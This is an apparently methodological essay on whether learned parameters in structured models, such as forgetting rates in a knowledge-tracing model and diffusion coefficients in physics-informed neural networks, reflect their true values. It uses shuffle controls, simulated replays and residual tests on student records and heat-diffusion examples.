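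Kostanian and Beklaryan trained the whole model on simulated students and five topics. It recovered the prerequisite graph, which shows which topics help with which others, with an F1 score of 1.0, so no links were missing or false. This score measures only which links exist, not whether the forgetting rates are right. The model's AUC was 0.717, against a ceiling of 0.720. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

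### Forgetting rates that followed difficulty

The real records came from 25,000 students in the Junyi dataset, which has 39 topics. Kostanian and Beklaryan trained the model five times with different random seeds. The learned forgetting rates put the topics in nearly the same order as their difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. Controlling for the number of answers per topic lowered the correlation only to 0.78. A plausible explanation is that students might forget hard topics sooner.

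However, the measure of difficulty was each topic's error rate in the same records. Under steady practice, mastery settles where learning and forgetting balance. Setting dk/dt to zero gives

k = a/(a + Λ)

A higher Λ therefore means lower steady mastery and more predicted errors. If students often get a topic wrong, gradient descent can improve the fit by raising that topic's Λ, whatever the reason for the errors.

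The next table shows this for a push of 0.3 per step and a slope β of 2.

| Λ | δ | Steady mastery | Right answers, steady practice | Right answers after five steps of rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 62% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 55% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 55% | 40% |

If students answer 55 percent of questions correctly, the last two rows fit equally well as long as practice continues. The errors come from fast forgetting in one row and from hard questions in the other. Only answers given after a rest can distinguish the two, and it takes about 600 of them to tell 36 percent from 40 with reasonable confidence. In a companion analysis, Kostanian and Beklaryan show that Λ and δ are exchangeable in the steady state, so the starting values and any regularisation determine how training divides the errors between them.

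About 97 percent of the gaps between answers in the Junyi records are shorter than an hour, and only 2.4 percent of answers follow a gap of a day or more. The records still show forgetting, since accuracy, adjusted for topic, falls from 75.1 percent after gaps of under an hour to 58.9 percent after gaps of over thirty days. But the answers after long gaps contribute far less to the loss than the others do.

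### Shuffling the answers and trying an older model

A forgetting rate should depend on when students gave their answers. For the first control, Kostanian and Beklaryan shuffled each student's answers and retrained the model. Shuffling preserves the number of right and wrong answers on every topic but destroys any pattern of learning followed by forgetting. The forgetting rate's correlation with difficulty was 0.829 after shuffling and 0.845 for the same run in the original order. The correlation therefore comes almost entirely from how often students erred on each topic, not from the order of their answers.

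The second control used Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s and which tutoring programs still use. In BKT a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Each skill has four parameters:

- the chance that a student knows it at the start
- the chance of learning it at each practice opportunity
- the chance of guessing right without knowing it
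- the chance of a slip, a wrong answer from a student who does know it

Across the Junyi topics, the learned slip parameter correlated with difficulty at 0.795 and the guess parameter at −0.699. Standard BKT has no forgetting mechanism. If a model without forgetting produces nearly the same correlation, the correlation can't be evidence that another model has learned forgetting.

*How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) describes a version of BKT with forgetting, in which a student who knows a skill loses it with probability F at each trial. If students learn the skill with probability T, the share who know it settles at T/(T + F), which has the same form as a/(a + Λ). A forgetting parameter in that model would tend to absorb errors in the same way. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018), by Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, gives independent support for the general point. It found that BKT's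 stationary distribution is related to an item response model, which is built for data from a single point in time. Once learning and forgetting are in balance, students' answers look much like the results of an ordinary test.

### Putting real time in and taking it out

The main runs measured time by the number of answers, so a month between two questions counted the same as a short pause. Λ may have failed to represent forgetting only because the model was not given the real elapsed time. Kostanian and Beklaryan therefore supplied it and compared the learned rates with a better reference, how steeply accuracy on each topic fell as the gaps got longer.

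The correlation with this slope was 0.49 with real time and 0.504 without it. The timestamps therefore contributed nothing to the correlation, so it does not show partial success. The rates from the version with real time also still had a correlation of 0.79 with difficulty.

This control is weaker than the shuffle because the program heavily compressed the clock. It replaced each gap with the logarithm of one plus its length in hours, then rounded the result to steps of 0.25, because training diverged otherwise. A thirty-day gap therefore counted as only about ten times as long as a one-hour gap. Kostanian and Beklaryan take the equal correlations as a sign that the records lack the information, but the result could look the same if the compression had removed some of it.

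### One rate for every topic

Next they replaced the 39 forgetting rates with a single shared one. The AUC on test students was 0.6553 before and after. In both versions, δ had a correlation of about 0.945 with difficulty, so the model already had a parameter that represented how hard each topic was. The separate forgetting rates followed difficulty as well, but the predictions didn't need them. (They might have mattered for the few answers after long gaps, which hardly affect the overall AUC.)

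Yet the separate rates were extremely stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 between any two of the five seeds. Someone who checked only whether training was reproducible would have seen no sign of a problem.

Agreement across seeds shows that the same data and training procedure lead to the same numbers, but not what those numbers measure. In the coating study, eight runs agreed on a wrong energy because they shared a starting value. If the Junyi runs also started Λ from the same value, the exchange between Λ and δ would have come out the same way each time. Disagreement between seeds is more informative because it clearly shows that something isn't determined.

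### Replaying the real schedule with known rates

The replay is the first of these controls in which the forgetting rates are known. Kostanian and Beklaryan kept the real practice schedule of all 25,000 students but replaced their answers with ones simulated by the fitted model. They chose the forgetting rates for the simulation and adjusted the difficulties to reproduce the real error rates. They then trained a new model on the simulated answers.

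In one version, every topic had a true rate of 0.05 per step. In the other, the rates varied between topics but were unrelated to difficulty.

| | Same rate for all topics | Rates unrelated to difficulty | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learned rates with difficulty | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of learned rates with true rates | – | 0.18 | unknown |
| Lowest learned rate | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
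| Median learned rate | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Highest learned rate | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

The first column shows the most damaging result in the study. All the topics had the same forgetting rate, but the model still learned rates that differed by a factor of almost three and varied with difficulty. This range is nearly identical to the one from real students. In the second version, the learned rates had a correlation of 0.25 with the true rates after allowing for difficulty, and the confidence interval included zero for three of the five seeds.

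On real students, a forgetting rate could be wrong because people don't forget according to this equation, and the other controls leave that possibility open. In the replay, the equation was correct by construction, and training still failed to recover the rates. A better theory of memory therefore wouldn't be enough by itself to fix the estimates from this schedule.

The simulated correlations are below 0.83, and Kostanian and Beklaryan have no explanation for the difference. Some of it could come from real forgetting or from any other feature of real students that the simulation lacks. The simulation also takes its transfer matrix, slopes and difficulties from the fitted model, so it describes the schedule's effect only near those values.

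### Checking that the controls can detect success

A control must be able to detect success as well as failure, so Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 students on 39 topics with a designed schedule. The schedule included isolated practice at two intensities and rests of at least 20 steps with tests at the start, middle and end. The true forgetting rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 per step.

The first attempt failed. With the planned parameter values, the correlation between learned and true rates was 0.11, compared with 0.10 after shuffling, with a spread of about 0.2 between seeds. A comparison that required no training showed why. A model given all the true rates predicted answers with an AUC only 0.0005 higher than one given the same rates assigned to the wrong topics. Forgetting had almost no detectable effect on the answers, so no method could have recovered it well.

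They then searched for values that made this difference larger and chose a setting where it was 0.018. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the learned and true rates was 0.40, and it fell to 0.03 when the answers were shuffled. The correlation dropped for every seed, as expected when a model has learned real forgetting.

The learned forgetting rates still had large errors. True rates between 0.01 and 0.2 came out between 0.044 and 0.073, so the learned rates for the fastest-forgotten topics were less than half the true values. The model had learned something about which topics students forget faster, but very little about the actual rates.

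The correlation with difficulty was 0.98 in the original order and 0.99 after shuffling. A researcher who shuffled these data and looked only at difficulty, as in the first Junyi control, would have seen almost no change and might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned nothing about forgetting. On Junyi, the shuffle therefore shows that the correlation with difficulty isn't evidence of forgetting, but it can't by itself prove that the learned rates contain no forgetting. The evidence that they contain none comes mostly from the replay.

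Kostanian and Beklaryan describe a sharp boundary in which recovery is exact with designed schedules and fails with passive records. Their own positive control makes the boundary look less sharp. A designed schedule gave no recovery at the first setting and partial recovery at the second, because the students' answers revealed mastery only indirectly. Recovery here requires informative measurements as well as good excitation.

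### What the model gives up

The restricted form reduces accuracy. On ASSISTments-2017, another set of student records, Cognitive-PINN had an AUC of 0.607, compared with 0.627 for BKT and 0.697 for Deep Knowledge Tracing, a recurrent neural network with no named parameters. Cognitive-PINN was less accurate than Deep Knowledge Tracing on all three ASSISTments datasets and less accurate than BKT on two. Kostanian and Beklaryan accept this because they want a model for which they can prove when the data determine the parameters. That is a reasonable use, but a school that only wants to predict the next answer would do better with one of the other models.

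The transfer matrix also did badly on real data. An expert had listed the prerequisites among the Junyi topics, and the learned matrix identified them with an AUC of 0.570 (range 0.534 to 0.609 across seeds). Random graphs of the same density sometimes did about as well.

Several of the controls on real answers were single training runs, and all the analyses used the same split of students. With only 39 topics, the original correlation has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.93. The difference between 0.829 and 0.845 is therefore not meaningful, and neither is the ranking of BKT below Cognitive-PINN. The controls do show that the correlation stays high when it should drop sharply.

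### The earlier argument about BKT

In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) presented three sets of BKT parameters that predict the same average performance at every practice opportunity. All three have a learning probability of 0.1 and a slip probability of 0.05. The last two columns of the table follow from the parameters.

| Knows the skill at the start | Guess | First answer right | First two answers both right |
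|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 51% |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 31% |

In the first row, more than half the students know the skill before they start. In the last row, almost none do, and most of the right answers are guesses. Beck and Chang concluded that even large amounts of performance data can't determine which row is correct.

The last column suggests otherwise. Students who know a skill tend to get it right repeatedly, while guessers are less consistent, so individual sequences of answers contain information that the average loses. van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, worked out the average curve. With S for slip, G for guess, T for learning and L for initial knowledge, the chance of a right answer after j opportunities is

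1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L)(1 − T)ʲ

G and L appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L), so the four parameters reduce to three quantities. This product is about 0.416 for all three sets. Fitting whole sequences removes the ambiguity, provided they include both right and wrong answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) likewise showed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions, using an existing result about hidden Markov models, which include BKT.

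They argued that the real problem was semantic model degeneracy, in which the best-fitting parameters can contradict the ideas behind the model even if the data determine them. In a later paper, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated students who improve a little with every exercise, then fitted BKT, which assumes that students learn a skill all at once. The fitted slip probability was between 0.41 and 0.45, which would mean that students who know the skill answer incorrectly more than four times out of ten. BKT has no state for half-learned skills, so the slip probability rises to account for the errors of students who are still improving.

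A tutoring program that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) stops the exercises once it estimates a 95 percent probability that the student knows the skill. At that point in the simulation, slow learners had a 49 percent chance of answering the next question correctly, and fast learners had a 60 percent chance. Fitting a separate BKT model to each group didn't close the gap.

Limits on the parameters wouldn't have caught the problem, because they can help exclude absurd values but not wrong values that are plausible. A common rule requires the slip and guess probabilities to stay below one half, and van de Sande derives a further limit on the learning probability. All three BKT models fitted to the gradual learners satisfy both. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro also discuss degenerate parameters and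 note that the usual fitting algorithm can get stuck in local minima.

Kostanian and Beklaryan describe their result as semantic degeneracy and call it the generic outcome on standard records. The label fits in that the forgetting rate ended up representing something else. But Doroudi and Brunskill's slips went wrong because the equation was wrong, which calls for a new model. The replay failed with the right equation but an uninformative schedule, so it needs new data instead. "Generic" also overstates the evidence, because the controls on real records used only Junyi.

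The 2007 argument already included a correlation with an outside quantity. Beck and Chang fitted BKT to data from 360 children learning to read 3,532 words. Ordinary fitting implied that the word "twist" takes 22,313 practice opportunities to master. Adding prior beliefs about typical parameter values reduced this to 15. It also raised the share of variation in estimated initial knowledge explained by word frequency from 1 percent to 16 percent. Word frequency is a better reference than Junyi's error rates because it comes from outside the data. But children presumably read common words correctly more often from the start, so the plain success rate on each word might follow frequency just as well as the estimates do. Comparing the two correlations would have been a simple baseline control.

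### A protocol for other models

A builder with a different structured model can adapt these controls as follows.

1. Find out where the reference values come from. If they come from the training data, work out whether the model's form already ties the parameter to them, for example by solving for the steady state.
2. Simulate data with the planned inputs, and compare predictions made with the true parameter values against predictions made with the same values assigned to the wrong items. This requires no training.
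3. Destroy the information that the parameter should depend on, and train again. For forgetting, that means shuffling the order of the answers. For the camera on the turning arm, it means reassigning the recorded arm angles at random, after which the learned distance between camera and pivot should shrink towards zero.
4. Compute the same correlation for a simple statistic or an older model that lacks the mechanism.
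5. Replace the separate values with one shared value and compare predictions on held-out data, especially on the cases where the parameter should matter most.
6. Replay the real inputs with simulated outputs, using known parameter values that are unrelated to the reference.
7. Simulate a case in which recovery should succeed. Check that it does and that it disappears under step 3. Report the parameter error as well as the correlation.

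Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend at least the shuffle and the simple baseline. The replay takes more work, but any serious claim about passive data should include it because it is the only one of these tests that combines the real inputs with known true values.

The shuffle and the positive control are uninformative if step 2 shows almost no difference, as in the first simulated setting. The learned values are then unrelated to the truth both before and after shuffling. Shuffling is also the wrong test for a parameter that doesn't depend on order. The thermometer's constant offset stays the same when the readings are reordered, but it may still be correct. Breaking the pairing between readings and true temperatures wouldn't test the offset either, because the average difference stays the same, so comparison with a reference instrument is a better check. A baseline is informative only if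 it lacks the mechanism. If BKT with forgetting had matched Cognitive-PINN's rates, the two models might both have been right.

The positive control has to resemble the real data. Kostanian and Beklaryan's successful simulation used slopes β between 2 and 3.5, while the slopes fitted to Junyi were around 1.4. The real answers therefore depend less on mastery than the simulated ones, and a shuffle that detects forgetting in the simulation could miss it at Junyi's slopes. Repeating the positive control with slopes of 1.4 would show whether this happens.

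## Judging a parameter when its true value is unknown

A simulation shows whether a method can recover a parameter under the simulated conditions. People fit structured models to real data because they don't know the parameter, so they can't compute the error in their estimate. To apply the simulated result to real data, they have to assume that the equation describes the real system, that the experiment is informative enough, and that training has minimized the loss. In most simulations the equation is right because the researcher used it both to generate the data and to fit them. With real data, researchers can check only the fitted model, its residuals (the differences between data and predictions) and the design of the experiment.

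### Coefficients trained along with a network

Physics-informed networks, which have an equation in the loss, are a typical case. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)*, trained the unknown coefficients of an equation together with the network that approximates its solution. One of their examples was Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that can form shocks:

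∂u/∂t + λ₁u ∂u/∂x − λ₂ ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the velocity, λ₁ is 1, and the viscosity λ₂ is about 0.0032. The table gives the percentage error in the learned viscosity.

| Data points | No noise | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 1,500 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

The error in λ₁ never exceeded 1.9 percent. The viscosity errors didn't grow steadily with the noise, and 500 clean points gave a worse estimate than 500 very noisy ones, so much of the error probably comes from training. Network size mattered too, since two layers of ten neurons gave a viscosity error of 104 percent even on clean data. For a simulated flow past a cylinder, the viscosity error was 4.7 percent without noise and 5.7 percent with 1 percent noise.

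These are good results for 2017, but in every case the data came from the equation the network was fitting. Even with such data, an accurate solution doesn't guarantee an accurate coefficient. Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Beyond Field Accuracy*, compared the errors in the solution and the coefficient across 24 trained networks and found a correlation of only 0.057.

### One rate fitted to three

Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, studies what happens when the equation is wrong. The test problem is heat spreading along a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero. The temperature is a sum of sine waves, or modes, that decay at different speeds:

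u(x, t) = sum over n of cₙ sin(nπx) exp(−αₙ(nπ)²t)

Modes 1, 3 and 5 have amplitudes of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. In one version they share a diffusion rate of 0.010, so the ordinary heat equation with a single rate α is correct. In another, their rates are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, as if one sensor summed heat arriving by three paths. The fitted equation still has a single rate. The table gives the relative error on data without noise.

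| Model | Data with one true rate | Data with three true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Single trainable rate, starting at 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.297 |
| Curve fit of a single rate, starting at 0.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.297 |
| Physics-informed network, starting at 0.5 | 0.0019 | 0.303 |
| One trainable rate per mode | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the model with an error of about 2 in 10⁸, the parameter started at its true value and never changed, so the error is only the rounding from storing 0.01 in single precision. The curve fit is better evidence because its starting value was fifty times too high.

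When the rod's three modes have different true rates, the single learned rate settles at 0.0070, which is wrong for all three. Fock measures its error against 0.010, the rate of the strongest mode, although this rod has no single true rate. The learned rate is closest to the third mode's rate because that mode, despite its smaller amplitude, responds strongly to a change in α and lasts longer than the fifth mode.

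The predictions remain accurate, with a typical error of 0.027, about 4 percent of the typical temperature. When the measurement noise is 0.02, this error is 1.36 times the noise. When the noise is 0.05 (7 percent of the typical temperature), the prediction error is smaller than the noise. The learned rate stays about 30 percent off throughout.

Agreement between architectures is not evidence that the rate is right either. A curve fit, a single trainable number and networks with 49 and 241 parameters all gave 0.00703. The two networks receive a constant input, so each produces just one number, and they minimise the same loss. The physics-informed network gave a slightly different value, 0.00694, because its loss also contains the equation.

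### Pseudo-true values

When the assumed equation is wrong, a parameter's pseudo-true value is the value that minimises the expected loss under that equation. With unlimited data, the estimate would converge to this value rather than to the true one. The pseudo-true value depends on the loss and on where and when the experimenter takes measurements.

Two decays are enough to show why. Suppose a signal starts at 1, and half of it decays at a rate of 1 per hour and half at 3 per hour:

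signal = ½ exp(−t) + ½ exp(−3t)

The designer assumes a single decay, exp(−at). If all the readings come from one moment t, the best-fitting rate is a = −ln(signal)/t, which fits the signal at that moment perfectly.

| Time of readings (hours) | Slow part | Fast part | Signal | Fitted rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.452 | 0.370 | 0.823 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.112 | 0.415 | 1.76 |
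| 1 | 0.184 | 0.025 | 0.209 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.001 | 0.069 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 1.17 |

At first both halves are present, and the fitted rate is close to the average of their rates, 2. Later only the slow half remains, so the fitted rate moves towards 1. Fitting a window of readings gives a rate between those at the start and end of the window. If both halves decayed at the same rate, every row would show that rate.

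Fock found the same kind of drift on the rod. Fitting the single rate to the first quarter of the observation period gave 0.0093, and fitting it to the last quarter gave 0.0066, a difference of 27 percent of the nominal 0.010. The fast fifth mode raises the early estimate but then decays, and the slower third mode lowers the later one.

More data makes a pseudo-true value look more certain. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, simulated cells growing back into a scratch across a dish, with a low-density growth rate of 1 per day. They recorded only the average density and fitted the standard logistic growth equation, which ignores where the cells are. They also fitted a version that learns how crowding slows growth. The table shows the 95 percent intervals for the growth rate.

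| Model | Readings per time point | Wide scratch | Narrow scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5 | 0.648–0.699 | 0.868–0.920 |
| Logistic | 200 | 0.689–0.697 | 0.909–0.918 |
| Learned crowding | 5 | 0.772–1.119 | 0.750–1.165 |
| Learned crowding | 200 | 0.909–1.054 | 0.952–1.112 |

With forty times as much data, the logistic model's intervals are much narrower and still exclude the true value. Someone comparing the two dishes would conclude that the cells grow at different rates, when only the scratch differs. The version with learned crowding gives wider intervals, but they all contain the true value. The crowding factor can't absorb the growth rate because it must equal one at zero density, much as requiring g(0) = 0 kept g from absorbing the camera's offset.

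### Testing the equation with the residuals

Fock proposes three checks that don't use the true rate. The first is an information-matrix test, which Halbert White introduced in 1982. It checks whether the residuals are larger where the predictions depend strongly on the learned rate.

For each data point, the program computes the residual r and the sensitivity χ, which is the change in the prediction per unit change in the rate. It also needs the second derivative of the prediction with respect to the rate, u″, and the variance of all the residuals, σ². It combines them into

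d = (χ²/σ²)(r²/σ² − 1) + r u″/σ²

If the equation is right and the noise is independent and equally strong everywhere, r averages to zero and r² averages to σ², so d averages to about zero. (This means that two ways of calculating the Fisher information agree.) Suppose instead that half the points have a sensitivity of 1 and an average squared residual of 1.5, and the other half have a sensitivity of 0 and an average squared residual of 0.5. Then σ² is 1 and the first part of d averages 0.25. The residuals are larger at the points that depend on the rate, which suggests that no value of the rate can fit those points properly.

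The test statistic is the number of points times the square of d's average, divided by the variance of d. To see how large it gets by chance, the program simulates 2,000 data sets from the fitted equation and sets the threshold at the value exceeded in only 5 percent of them. On the rod the threshold was about 2.4. With the correct equation the statistic was typically 0.19, and it exceeded the threshold in one of 30 data sets. With three rates lumped into one it was typically 224, and it exceeded the threshold in all 30. Results were similar for a physics-informed network that Fock trained fully and then froze, with two false alarms in 30 and 30 correct warnings in 30.

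The test doesn't require knowing the noise level in advance, unlike comparing the residuals with the instrument's noise. But simpler tests of whether neighbouring residuals resemble each other also detected the lumped rates in all 30 data sets, and Fock claims no advantage over these simpler tests for detecting a wrong equation.

### Testing whether the experiment could show a named effect

If the residual test finds no problem, the equation may be right, or the experiment may be unable to show what is wrong with it. To check for the second possibility, the user chooses a richer equation, such as one with a separate rate for each mode, and calculates, without fitting it, how precisely the experiment could measure the extra rate.

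The program calculates how strongly each separate rate would affect the data if all of them equalled the fitted one. It then removes the part of the fifth rate's effect that changes in the other rates could imitate. What remains gives a standard error, and the statistic is

T = (fifth rate / its standard error)²

A value below 1 means the standard error is larger than the rate. This rule is a threshold, not a statistical test, so it has no false-alarm rate.

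| Amplitude of fifth mode | T | Standard error as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,159 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.216 | 215% |
| 0 | 0 | unlimited |

Fock checked the prediction by fitting the richer equation. At an amplitude of 0.1, the standard error was 2.1 percent of the rate, compared with a predicted 2.2 percent. At an amplitude of 0.001, 12 of the 30 fits reached the limits set for the rate.

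Fock then gave only the fifth mode a different rate and reduced its amplitude to 0.001. The residual test exceeded its threshold in 2 of 30 data sets, the same as for a correct equation, and T was 0.216. The remedy is a different experiment, such as one that heats the rod in a pattern with more of the fifth mode. The single rate should still be about right for the modes the sensor can detect.

The calculation can also point to the wrong parameter. In another experiment the fifth mode was absent, but the first and third had different rates, so the fitted equation was wrong for modes that were plainly visible. The residual test missed this in 11 of 30 data sets. In those cases Fock's procedure correctly shows that the experiment can't resolve the fifth rate, but the error is in the first and third rates.

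T also depends on the fitted rate, which may be far from the true one. If observation starts late enough, a fifth mode with a true rate of 0.020 has already decayed, and T calculated from the true rates falls below 1. At the fitted rate of about 0.007, the mode would still be present, so T calculated from the fitted rate stays above 286.

### Comparing time windows

For the third check, the user divides the observation period into separate windows, fits the rate in each, and computes

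Q = sum over windows of (fitted rate − weighted average)²/(standard error)²

In the example with two decays, readings around half an hour give a rate of 1.76 and readings around two hours give 1.34. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, Q is about 9. If the rate were constant, Q for two windows would average about 1 and exceed 3.8 only 5 percent of the time.

On the rod, Fock used four windows and set the threshold with simulated data. Q exceeded the threshold in all 30 data sets with lumped rates. It also exceeded it in 4 of 30 with the correct equation, which was above the 10 percent limit Fock had set beforehand for false alarms. In a larger run, there were 11 false alarms in 200. This check takes more computation than the others because a network needs a separate training run for each window.

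The windows should be chosen before anyone looks at the estimates, and each must contain enough information to determine the rate. Estimates that differ between windows can also mean that the coefficient really changes over time. Browning and colleagues' two scratches allow a similar comparison between experiments, in which the logistic model's intervals don't overlap.

### What to change after a warning

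The same warning can come from a wrong equation or from a network that hasn't finished training. To tell them apart, Fock fits the equation to the same data with an exact formula or a numerical solver instead of a network.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Residual test warns for the network and the direct fit | Wrong equation | The equation |
| Residual test warns for the network only | Unfinished training | The training |
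| T is below 1 | Experiment can't resolve the named effect | The experiment |
| Rates differ between windows in both fits | Wrong equation, or a coefficient that changes over time | The equation |
| Rates differ between windows for the network only | Training that ends differently in each window | The training |

If none of these warnings appears, the experiment has produced no evidence against the equation, but the equation may still be wrong. Fock reports an example in which one test usually misses the error. A simulated rod loses heat along its length at a rate h, but the fitted equation omits the term for this loss, −hu. The residual test detects the loss reliably at h = 0.16 and in all 30 data sets from 0.23, but in only 2 of 30 at 0.18, because the positive and negative contributions to d cancel near that value. The true diffusion rate is 0.010, but the fitted rate is 0.0189, so a user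 relying on this test could report almost twice the true value. Comparing windows reveals the problem in all 30 data sets, as the fitted rate rises from 0.0138 in the first quarter to 0.0229 in the last. The simpler tests for patterns in the residuals also detect it every time.

Correlated noise causes false alarms. When the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, the residual test rejects the correct equation in 6 of 30 data sets, and when it is 0.8, in 11 of 30. Simulating noise in blocks to preserve the correlation reduces this to at most 3 of 30, and the test still rejects the wrong equation. Noise that is stronger where the predictions are more sensitive to the rate should also cause false alarms, since it can't be distinguished from a structural error using d. Fock didn't run that case.

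High noise, by contrast, makes the residual test miss the lumped rates more often. The test detects them in every data set at up to 7 percent noise, but in only 30 percent of data sets at about 14 percent noise and 10 percent at about 29 percent noise. This is worrying because prediction error is least informative at the same high noise levels.

### Networks that stop before the minimum

Fock also trained a network with a separate solution and rate for each of the three modes, which is the correct equation for those data. The residual test rejected the network in 30 of 200 data sets. The network had underestimated the fifth rate by about 13 percent, and the error was still about 9 percent when the final stage of training was allowed four times as many steps. A direct fit of the same equation produced 4 warnings in 200 data sets, so the problem came from the training.

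On this rod, a direct curve fit is simpler and far more accurate than the network, so it is unclear why anyone would use the network's estimate. A network is more attractive when the equation takes a lot of computation to solve or contains unknown functions, but a direct fit may also be hard to obtain in those cases.

A parameter can be partly checked without knowing its true value. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) calculate which coefficient best fits a frozen network's solution. For Burgers' equation, they evaluate A = ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x and B = ∂²u/∂x² at many points. The λ₂ that best fits A = λ₂B is the sum of A × B divided by the sum of B². They designed this test for networks trained with a coefficient that came from a configuration file and might be out of date or in the wrong units. The test flagged 3 of 300 networks trained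 with the documented value, and every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2 percent or more.

The result is the coefficient that the network's solution obeys, which may differ from the one in nature. It is still useful when a trainable coefficient appears only in the loss, because a gap between the reported value and the one the solution obeys shows that the coefficient and the network haven't converged to the same equation. Across 240 training runs, Zhang and Tao found that the errors in the learned coefficients closely followed the values that best fit the networks' imperfect solutions. They needed the true coefficients to measure those errors, and they explain that without them the same calculation describes only how stable the reported value is.

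A lower training loss doesn't mean that a parameter is closer to its true value. McShannon and Dietrich trained networks on the flow in a box with a moving lid, some of them with a viscosity one third too low. Partway through training, the networks with the wrong viscosity had the lower loss, 0.0063 compared with 0.0075. A smaller viscosity shrinks one of the terms in the loss, so the two losses aren't comparable.

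### Held-out error, plausible values and stable estimates

Most people who publish a learned coefficient offer simpler evidence, a small error on held-out data. This shows that the network hasn't merely memorised its training data. But the equation could still be wrong if the held-out points come from the same times and conditions, because every split then has the same pseudo-true value (the value that makes the wrong equation fit best). Holding out a whole time window or a differently prepared experiment is a stricter test, and refitting the coefficient on that data is stricter still.

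Checking that a value is plausible catches gross errors, such as the negative masses in the calibrated robot. But on Fock's rod, 0.0070 would pass any such check, since it lies between the true rates. Checking that an estimate is stable across data splits catches one that depends on a few readings, but Browning and colleagues' logistic model would pass that check easily.

Gallego, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) follow the usual sequence in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Infer the Perpendicular Energy Conductivity*. They wanted to know how easily heat crosses the magnetic field at the edge of the plasma in TJ-II, a fusion device in Spain. Theory doesn't give a reliable value there because turbulence carries much of the heat. One network represents this conductivity as a function of density and temperature, and two others reconstruct the measured profiles.

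On simulated profiles, the learned conductivity was within 10 percent of the true value wherever there were enough data. The researchers then applied the method to real measurements. They judged reliability by repeating the fit on resampled data, and used known scaling laws to judge whether the trends made sense. They call the result an initial estimate, which seems right. The simulated profiles came from the same simplified equation as the fit, so the 10 percent doesn't include errors in that equation, which assumes equal ion and electron temperatures and neglects heat lost as radiation. Resampling doesn't test those assumptions either. The scaling laws come from the confined plasma further in, and Gallego and colleagues warn that they may not hold at the edge.

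Zhang and Tao suggest a more informative simulation, similar to the replay of the students' practice schedule but run with several candidate values around the reported one. This shows how large an error to expect if the simulator is right. In their tests, even a direct fit of the correct equation was off by 2.3 percent on average for one equation and 17.5 percent for Burgers' equation, so nobody should expect a network to measure the viscosity in Burgers' equation to within 1 percent from such data. The simulator should also contain effects that the fitted equation omits, so that the expected error reflects possible errors in the physics.

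### A coefficient checked against a laboratory measurement

Sometimes another instrument can measure the same coefficient. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied plates of plastic reinforced with flax fibres in *Thermal diffusivity characterization of impacted composites using evaporative cryocooling excitation*. They struck four plates with 2 or 6 joules of energy, cooled the surface for two seconds with an evaporating coolant, and recorded the temperature with an infrared camera. A physics-informed network learned the thermal diffusivity, which determines how fast heat spreads through the material. The reference value came from a standard method that times the plate's response to a two-millisecond flash of light.

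The table gives diffusivities in square millimetres per second. The aged plates had spent a month in a salt spray chamber.

| Plate | Struck area, reference | Struck area, learned | Sound area, reference | Sound area, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged, 2 joules | 0.418 | 0.300 | 0.421 | 0.300 |
| Aged, 6 joules | 0.527 | 0.455 | 0.434 | 0.311 |
| Not aged, 2 joules | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.396 |
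| Not aged, 6 joules | 0.477 | 0.642 | 0.394 | 0.501 |

The errors average about 21 percent and range from 0.25 to 34.6 percent, although the paper's text states that none exceeds 30 percent. Zhu and colleagues consider these errors acceptable. But guessing 0.4 everywhere, roughly their value for undamaged material, would have given an average error of only 8 percent. Neither the network's temperature curves nor its smoothly falling loss showed how inaccurate its estimates were.

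The estimates for both areas of a plate tend to be wrong in the same direction, though, too low for the aged plates and too high for the unaged plate struck with 6 joules. This suggests a cause the two areas share, such as how the plate was cooled. Comparisons within a plate are more reliable than the individual estimates. In both plates struck with 6 joules, the network correctly found a higher diffusivity in the struck area, although it overestimated the difference.

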